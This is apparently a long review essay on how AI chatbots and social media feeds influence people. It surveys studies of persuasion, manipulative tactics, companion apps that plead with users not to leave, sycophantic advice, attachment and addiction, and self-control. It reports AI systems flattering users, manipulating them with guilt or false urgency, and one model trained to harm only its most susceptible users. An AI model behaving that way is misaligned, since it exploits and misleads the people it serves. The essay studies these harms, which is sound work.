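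Chatbots persuaded people most by giving them information. Those that the researchers told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. But the instruction to use facts also made chatbots less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. The false claims may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

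Lin and colleagues studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland for a 2025 paper in *Nature*. They found that chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

This kind of influence is difficult to classify. A chatbot that offers evidence seems to persuade rationally, but nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. On Klenk's account, the chatbot manipulates people if it chose its claims only because they work, even if every claim is true. On the fourth view, only the six or seven false claims are objectionable.

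### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested whether manipulative tactics make a chatbot more persuasive. They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some people read cards that argued for one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side without inventing information. For another group, the model had added instructions to use tactics such as false urgency and appeals to guilt and fear.

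The table shows what share of the people who began on the opposite side changed sides, calculated from the numbers Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Topic | Read cards | Talked to a model with a goal | Talked to a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policies and investments, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference only for supplements. On that topic, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews, and participants found the model repetitive.

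Some people also acted on their new opinions. About 40% of those who discussed a policy with either version of the model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. Donations did not rise significantly. In the investment experiment, 60% to 62% of those who had talked to the model put some of their bonus into their chosen funds, compared with 52% of those who had not.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal, but the instructed model did not change significantly more minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less belief change, possibly because people recognised and resisted them, while attacks on other groups and attempts to cast doubt on other sources were associated with more. Another AI model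 did the counting, and it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples, so the rates are approximate.

This is a good reason to distinguish process harm from outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues would object to a guilt trip even if it failed, whereas on the fourth view a failed guilt trip is usually unobjectionable. A large change of mind doesn't establish manipulation, because the investors may have learned more from asking questions than others did from reading cards, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons. The experiment also doesn't settle the companion case, because a plea that does little to change someone's politics might still keep him in a conversation.

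Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied advice on more personal matters in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their PUPPET experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o about everyday matters, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making the user depend on it, or intended to support the user's wellbeing.

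People's ratings of a related belief changed by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, but this figure adds together movements in both directions and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. The median change was close to zero. More informatively, a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the belief it served. Automated tools for detecting manipulative language did little to predict how far anyone would move. The researchers measured beliefs only at the end of the session, so the changes may not have lasted. In a follow-up experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), pointing out the chatbot's tactics as it used them reduced the shift by 78%.

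### Changing what a feed shows

For several years, the best-known experiments on feeds suggested that ranking had little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. These users saw a different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their attitudes or in polarisation.

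Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

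People who switched the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, did not shift back in their views. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was turned off. An experiment that only turns off the ranking may therefore show no effect because the ranking has already influenced people. Facebook and Instagram differ from X in other ways, so this may not fully explain the 2020 results.

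Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take longer than a few weeks to change. The main result depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study began, and who may react to ranking differently from other users.

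*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. For a week before the 2024 election, the extension showed some people fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and others more.

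People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the true effects could be close to zero or more than four degrees, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but had no significant effect on their emotions afterwards.

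About three quarters of the participants noticed no difference in their experience of X. Feeds can therefore change people's feelings without their knowledge, which is what worries Susser and colleagues. Participants could see the posts but not why they appeared where they did.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Chatbots that move opinions by nine points in nine minutes aren't necessarily more powerful than a feed that moves feelings by two degrees in a week, because the systems were given different goals. The researchers told the chatbots to change people's minds about a particular issue, but as far as the experiment can show, nobody told X's ranking system to make its users more conservative. A fairer test would compare the chatbots with a feed that chose every post to change a user's mind about one policy, or compare existing feeds with the incidental influence of an assistant that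 has no political goal.

The comparison groups differ too. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with no persuasive conversation, whereas the feed experiments compared one version of a feed with another. Most participants in the feed experiments had already used social media for years. If a feed had changed their opinions long ago, both groups would start with those changes, and comparing the groups would not reveal them.

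Paying people to take part is a bigger limitation for the British chatbot study than for the X study. The British participants had to send only two messages but sent seven on average, so many seem to have been interested. But they had set time aside for a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot. The X users were also paid, but they used their own accounts and saw posts much as they usually would.

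Feed experiments may also miss effects that spread from one person to another. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and these posts reach people in every group in the experiment. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers doesn't reverse this. Experiments on assistants could eventually miss such effects too, if people repeat to their friends what a chatbot told them.

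The experiments therefore suggest only that an assistant can be very persuasive per minute of attention when its operator gives it something to sell or a side to argue for. People have spent much more time on feeds than with assistants, but nobody has measured the total effect of feeds.

### Multiplying a small effect

Even a weak influence can have large effects if it reaches enough people. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. Suppose that 1% of them ask for a product recommendation in a given week and that every assistant has instructions to favour sponsors. In the book experiment, persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with neutral descriptions. If the effect on real shoppers were only a tenth as large, the total would be:

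700,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0344 ≈ 240,000 changed purchases a week

That is about 12.5 million purchases a year. If each one left the buyer $5 worse off, buyers would lose about $63 million a year, even though roughly 97 out of every 100 people who asked would have made the same kind of choice anyway. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show why a company can't dismiss an influence just because most users resist it.

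A similar calculation can compare the two products. Imagine a feed and an assistant with 100 million users each. Suppose the feed shifts every user's opinion on some issue by a lasting half point on a 100-point scale. Suppose 2% of the assistant's users have a persuasive political conversation with it, which moves them by 9.4 points, and 40% of that effect lasts. The average lasting shift across all the assistant's users is then:

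0.02 × 9.4 × 0.40 ≈ 0.075 points

The feed would move average opinion almost seven times as far as the assistant would, even though the assistant would move each person it persuaded more than seven times as far as the feed would move a typical user. The assistant would have the larger effect if more than about 13% of its users had conversations this persuasive. Which product has more influence overall may therefore depend more on how often people ask for advice than on how persuasive each conversation is.

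### One adviser for millions of people

These totals might just be many small wrongs added together. If a company betrays a million borrowers, each has the same complaint she would have if she were the only one. But influence from one source can have effects that the same amount of influence from many sources would not.

Suppose a million voters ask someone for advice before an election, and 1% of them switch candidates as a result. If each voter has a different adviser and the advisers are equally likely to favour either side, most of the 10,000 switches cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about 100 votes (the square root of 10,000). If they all ask the same assistant and it favours one candidate, the net change is 10,000 votes, a hundred times larger, even though the same number of people changed their minds for the same sorts of reasons.

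No voter is treated worse in the second case, but everyone who has to live with the result has an additional complaint, including people who have never used the assistant. A lender that offers the best rate could make a similar complaint if a popular assistant always recommended its competitor. On Aytac's account of domination, people may have reason to object even before anything happens. Someone who holds the fourth view would wait for deception or real damage before objecting, though a distorted election could easily count as damage.

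Newspapers and broadcasters have long been able to push large audiences in one direction, so correlated influence did not begin with assistants. The conservative shift on X illustrates that feeds can do this too, even though each user sees something different. Assistants differ mainly in that they advise people in millions of private conversations, so opponents can't easily read the advice and reply, as they can with a newspaper.

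Competition between assistants might limit their overall effect on the market, because companies with different sponsors would promote different products and partly cancel out each other's influence. But switching assistants may not protect a shopper from persuasion, since Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how well five models from different companies sold sponsored books. Competition also wouldn't cancel out a mistake that all the models had learned from similar training data, and a borrower who consults two assistants built on the same model doesn't get an independent second opinion.

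It is also unclear whether persuasive AI will remain limited to a few organizations. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick its most promising replies. If many groups can do this, they may push people toward different views, although people would face more persuasion overall. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. A company that openly took sides might therefore lose some influence, which gives companies with political aims a reason to hide them.

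Having a single source can also make mistakes easier to correct. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, whereas retraining thousands of human advisers would take years. But an assistant's reach also means that its errors can affect more people before anyone notices. A financial adviser who misleads one client in a thousand may never mislead anyone in a short career, while an assistant with 700 million weekly users that misled one in a thousand would mislead 700,000 people in a week.

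## Harm to users: dependence, loneliness and judgement

An influence can change what millions of people think or buy without leaving most of them worse off. Whether feeds and chatbots harm their users is a separate question, and on the fourth view nearly everything depends on the answer. The most informative studies randomly assign people to different products, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the product. Surveys and online posts can cover people whom researchers could not ethically put at risk, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused those people's problems.

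### Pleas at the end of a conversation

The companion case has close counterparts in real products. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o chatted as the user for four exchanges, then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

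About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. Companies also write such appeals themselves. Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts a message warning that they would lose "the love that we shared" (Shen, Huang and colleagues, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, 2026).

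To find out whether such appeals work, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "I exist solely for you" and a plea not to leave stayed for another 42 seconds. The most effective reply, which said only that the chatbot had one more thing to say, kept people for another 98 seconds. They sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.2 after the ordinary farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is therefore relative to a very low baseline.

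Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of appeal. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves, and guilt explained none of the effect. The finding on guilt fits poorly with the usual description of the companion case, although someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel more guilt than someone who started 15 minutes ago. Among a sample of those who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One person assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

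In a further experiment, people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Needy or coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it publicly. Hinting that there was more to say had neither effect, although readers found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. This hint was the tactic that kept people longest, yet it was among the least likely to provoke complaints, so a company that waited for complaints could easily miss it.

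On the fourth view, few of these participants had much to complain about, since they lost a minute or two and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. A defender of the third view can object that the replies undermined a stopping point, and the repeated goodbyes support that objection. The most effective reply would take about eight hours of someone's time if it worked every night for a year, but people would probably learn to ignore it.

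### Attachment and loneliness

Companion chatbots could also affect people through months of ordinary conversation. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity at different strengths. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship. The warmest joked, talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, and expressed an interest in getting closer to the user.

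At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to four points. But over the month, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported six points more sadness when conversations ended, and finished the trial more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people with an addiction can want something more while liking it less.

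The warmer versions briefly lifted people's moods but had no detectable effect on their emotional health, loneliness or social connections after a month. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations. If that is right, the average user formed an attachment but got no lasting benefit that the researchers could measure.

The trial also followed each person's ratings over time. In 23% of participants, the wish to continue grew while their enjoyment declined. Kirk and colleagues calculate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version, or a little over four percentage points. When people also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. The pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, and the comparison groups used deliberately cold chatbots or talked about politics. Sadness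 at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, because the warmest one put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. A company that tuned a chatbot to short-term ratings might therefore come close to maximizing attachment without trying to.

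A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also lasted four weeks and had 981 participants. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would be better off without one.

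Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help. De Freitas and his colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a similar benefit from a commercial companion app. In trials among adolescents and young adults, chatbots have also reduced mental distress by a small to moderate amount. These results don't conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which compared warm chatbots with cold ones. A chatbot might help lonely people just by replying to them, and its declarations of friendship might add nothing.

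The benefit also depends on what people would otherwise do. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared daily conversations with a supportive chatbot to daily conversations with a randomly chosen human peer. According to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, talking to the peer helped more with loneliness. A man who talks to his AI companion when nobody else is awake may lose nothing by it. But if those conversations replace messages to a new colleague, they may leave him lonelier than he would have been, even if he feels better after each one.

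### Flattering advice

A general assistant can do harm in a single conversation if it gives bad advice about a relationship. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people who had answered similar requests for advice. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 posts selected because the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

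Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined that they were in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. Those who read the supportive reply were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 21% in the second. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 10%, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and made them more certain they had been right.

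The smaller figure is the better guide to ordinary use, though it measures what people intended to do, and some of them may never have owed anyone an apology. In the imagined disputes, the comparison reply told people they were wrong, so criticism, rather than flattery, may account for part of the difference. One explanation for the results, from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, is that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or how the dispute might look from their side. Participants still rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and trusted it more.

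These results support the second view, with one qualification. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. But flattery affected people more if they considered the adviser objective. The danger therefore seems to come from people trusting an adviser to be impartial rather than from human-like design.

Flattery can also harm people who never use an assistant. If an assistant's flattery persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, she is harmed too. All four views are mainly about what an influence does to the person who receives it, so a complaint on her behalf would need a separate argument.

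Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a flattering chatbot, and others had 12 with a neutral or a challenging one. They discussed personal dilemmas in which encouragement might be harmful, such as whether to end a friendship. At the end, people who had used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people.

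This is probably because people had begun to judge others against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot. In the group with the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a separate experiment, a single flattering conversation led people to expect that being understood by a friend or relative would take more effort.

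A fifth of a point is a small change, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. But the study's main effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, so these effects don't seem limited to an isolated minority. When another group tried all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them and found it easy to talk to.

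This combination is awkward for the fourth view. People prefer the flattering chatbot and feel better after talking to it, but may not notice that their friends have begun to seem slightly disappointing. Someone who judged the product only by its users' satisfaction would find nothing wrong.

### Reports of chatbot addiction

Month-long trials provide little evidence about people who have used a chatbot for years and feel unable to stop. Many of these people describe their experiences on Reddit. The largest analysis, *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), collected 248,830 posts from seven communities concerned with AI companions and chatbots. A language model found 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion and checked them for six signs of addiction, such as failed attempts to quit and damage to the rest of the person's life.

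The most common sign was using the chatbot to change one's mood. Signs of disruption to daily life made up a 25% share where the chatbot acted as a coach, which is more than one might expect from the usual worries about artificial romance. The posts described about as many benefits as harms (11,245 against 10,852 by the researchers' count). Emotional support was the most common benefit.

Some of the signs are very mild. One user wrote that she had sent her companion a picture of a burrito and was now blushing and distracted at work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, because her mood changed and the chatbot dominated her thoughts. A new relationship with a human boyfriend could have had the same effects. The researchers acknowledge that they can't diagnose anyone from a post, and that Reddit probably over-represents people with extreme experiences.

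Self-selected posts can't show how common addiction is, because nobody knows how many users had no problem and so wrote nothing. They also can't show whether the chatbot caused the distress or attracted people who were already distressed.

The posts are better evidence about what dependence can be like. Shen and her colleagues studied 334 entries in detail and distinguished people absorbed in role-play, people attached to an artificial friend or partner, and people who couldn't stop asking questions. The last group shows that people can become dependent on an assistant that doesn't pretend to care about them. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition, because there is too little evidence that it seriously impairs people's lives.

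*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) focuses on 3,930 posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. These users turned to companions for comfort, to explore who they were and to rehearse difficult conversations. Some also described neglecting school and replacing their friends. They felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial, which weakens the defence that users understand they are talking to software. An AI model estimated the users' ages from clues such as references to exams, and it was instructed to prioritise quotations about dependence and distress. The study therefore can't show whether teenagers more often benefit or suffer.

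### Leaving social media

Researchers have stronger evidence about the average effects of social media, because they can pay people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues describe a trial in which American Facebook users deactivated their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day for these users, some of which they spent with family and friends, and they knew less about the news. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

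Before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues ran a larger trial with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for only one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. Participants in both trials knew they had left, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. But their friends were still using the platforms, and people might benefit more if everyone left together.

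Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got closer to measuring that collective effect in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004, so they compared the change in students' mental health after it arrived with the change at colleges that didn't yet have it. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently in part because students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

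That is the feeling exploited in the feed case, but Facebook reached these colleges before it introduced its news feed in 2006, so the harm to students evidently didn't require a ranking algorithm. Trials in which people leave a platform don't isolate the effect of ranking either, because participants also give up their friends' messages and photographs. These studies show that social media can do a little harm on average, but not how much of that harm comes from engagement optimisation. Piccardi and colleagues did isolate the effect of ranking, but they detected no emotional effects outside the time people spent on X.

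### The dispute over teenagers

Most participants in the trials above were adults, but the fiercest argument is about adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm since the early 2010s. His best evidence is that the rise began in several countries at about the time teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones, and that it was especially steep among girls, who use social media more heavily than boys. Evidence from Facebook's spread through colleges also supports his claim, as does an exploratory result from the 2020 trial, in which women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram.

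Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that studies of adolescents have mostly found small or mixed associations, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media differently. Some of the best evidence for her side came in 2019, when Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing.

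Haidt and Jean Twenge object that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation with poor mental health at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which is still modest and would explain about 2% to 4% of the variation. The surveys also can't show whether the social media use or the poor mental health came first. But social media could still do a few people serious harm, just as peanuts can kill a child with an allergy even though they explain very little of the variation in children's health.

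Experiments haven't settled the dispute either. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that some of the experiments lasted only a day or so, when people might be in withdrawal, and that the longer ones tended to show benefits. Their explanation is plausible, but regrouping studies after seeing their results gives weaker evidence than a trial designed to test the idea. Few of the experiments involved younger teenagers, and an experiment on one teenager at a time can't reproduce what would happen if all her friends left too.

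The trials among adults and the evidence from colleges both suggest that social media does a small amount of harm on average, and the harm may be larger for young women. The sceptics are right, though, that nobody has shown social media to be the main cause of the rise in teenage mental illness.

### Small averages and severe cases

The same average can result from very different patterns. An average fall in wellbeing of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that 3% of users fall by two standard deviations, a serious deterioration, while the other 97% don't change (0.03 × 2 = 0.06). Ine Beyens and colleagues found signs of such differences in 2020, when they repeatedly asked 63 Dutch adolescents how they felt after browsing social media. About 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

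Trials are also bad at detecting rare disasters. If 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none has a mental health crisis, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 700 million users, that would be 2.1 million people. The real number is probably far lower, since researchers would have noticed a catastrophe on that scale, but the trial alone couldn't rule it out. Researchers also have to monitor participants' welfare, as Kirk and colleagues did, which gives participants protection that people using a chatbot alone don't have.

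Evidence about the worst harm comes mainly from individual cases, such as the crises that journalists found among ChatGPT users and the deaths that families blame on chatbots in lawsuits. A chatbot's transcripts may show that it encouraged a delusion or discouraged someone from seeking help. It is harder to trace one person's breakdown to the order of posts in a feed, so the lack of equally vivid cases against feeds is weak evidence that they are safer.

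The evidence is consistent with feeds doing slight harm to many people and chatbots doing severe harm to a few, but much of this contrast may come from the research methods. The large feed trials compared using a platform with leaving it, while the chatbot trials mostly compared one chatbot with another. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by paying thousands of regular chatbot users to stop for six weeks and asking how they felt.

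The two patterns of harm also support different moral views. Slight losses spread across millions of people favour the third view, which can add them together. The fourth view is strongest when a vulnerable person suffers catastrophic harm, because that harm matters whether or not anyone manipulated her. A chatbot designed to help users could do as much harm by misunderstanding a suicidal user as one designed to keep her online.

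Manipulation can still make severe harm harder to detect. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to harm only its most susceptible users. In a trial of a chatbot that behaved this way, the average user might be content.

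## Do users choose the time they spend?

Companies often judge how content people are with a product by how much they use it. If someone opens an app every evening and stays for an hour, she seems to prefer using it to anything else she could have done in that hour. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it treats people's choices as evidence of what they want. It is especially useful to defenders of the fourth view, who judge an influence partly by whether it leaves someone worse off by her own standards. If heavy use reliably showed that people valued their time on a product, these defenders could dismiss most complaints about attention capture.

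### A model of impulsive and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will move it out of reach. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he could more safely assume that she wanted more.

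Their model gives each user of a platform two sets of preferences. Her impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. Her considered self decides whether to open the app and, when impulse doesn't take over, whether to stay. The model has four main quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to her considered self.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time a post takes.
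- q is the probability, after each post, that her considered self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post appeals to her impulsive self, so that she carries on without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

While her considered self wants more, she gains v − W per post on average, and this phase lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. After that she gets nothing from the posts, but impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs her W. If she visits at all, the averages are:

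Posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She reads five posts and gains 2.5. If the platform finds posts that interest her considered self for longer, q might rise to 6/7. She then reads seven posts and gains 3.5. Suppose instead that the platform finds posts that are harder to stop looking at, so q stays at 0.8 and p rises to 2/3. She again reads seven posts, but her considered self didn't want the last two, and her gain falls to 0.5.

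A platform that measured only visit length would record the same improvement in both cases. If p rose above about 0.71, her net value would turn negative and she would stop opening the app. This may be why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Visits can also become longer and less valuable even when users aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to connect her headphones to her phone would rather watch one clear video than five poor ones. An assistant that spread a simple answer over ten messages would waste her time in the same way.

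The platform in this model tries only to make its users happy, but can still harm them by misreading their behaviour. But the model assumes that considered preferences are the ones that count. Someone who plans to spend the evening on her tax return and watches comedy instead may decide afterwards that the plan was the mistake. The model also can't establish how much real use is impulsive.

### Limits that people set for themselves

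*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits, which took effect the next day. In this group, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Nobody paid them to do so, and people who were happy with their use had no reason to restrict it. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

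The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. Over three weeks, these people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Use therefore seems to be partly a habit, in which time spent today makes people likely to spend more tomorrow.

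From these results, Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This well-known figure depends on an economic model. The limits themselves reduced use by only 16%, and the rest is the model's estimate of how habit would multiply the effect over time. The figure also includes web browsing, much of which isn't social media.

The effect varied widely around the average. A later summary, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts it at less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place before short videos became so popular, so the share could be quite different now.

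If the estimate is right, people would have chosen in advance to spend more than two thirds of the time they spend on these apps. Someone who overuses a product may still be better off with it than without it. The 2026 summary values the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, but it cites estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its users.

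It also suggests a way to distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it when they choose in advance. An engaging feature makes them want to allow themselves more time. This would help the third view deal with gripping novels and funny videos, because researchers could ask people whether they wanted to switch a feature off for tomorrow.

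### Users who would prefer a world without the product

People may also use a product mainly because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study of more than 1,000 American college students, whose answers could determine real payments. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, and Instagram users wanted $47. But TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24, and Instagram users $6, to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own.

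By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred everyone to leave. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without navigation apps, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results.

The estimated size of the trap depends on how researchers ask about it. When they asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with 57% for Instagram. Some students may have wanted a month's break but not a permanent one. The sample was also self-selected, because only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study.

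Better self-control wouldn't help these students, who may be making a sensible choice given what their friends are doing. Donaldson (2026) writes in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* that platforms "just need to make leaving worse than staying." Companies can therefore profit from making it unpleasant not to use their products. The 2024 paper gives the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, drawing attention to anyone who doesn't own an iPhone.

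### What users say they want to see

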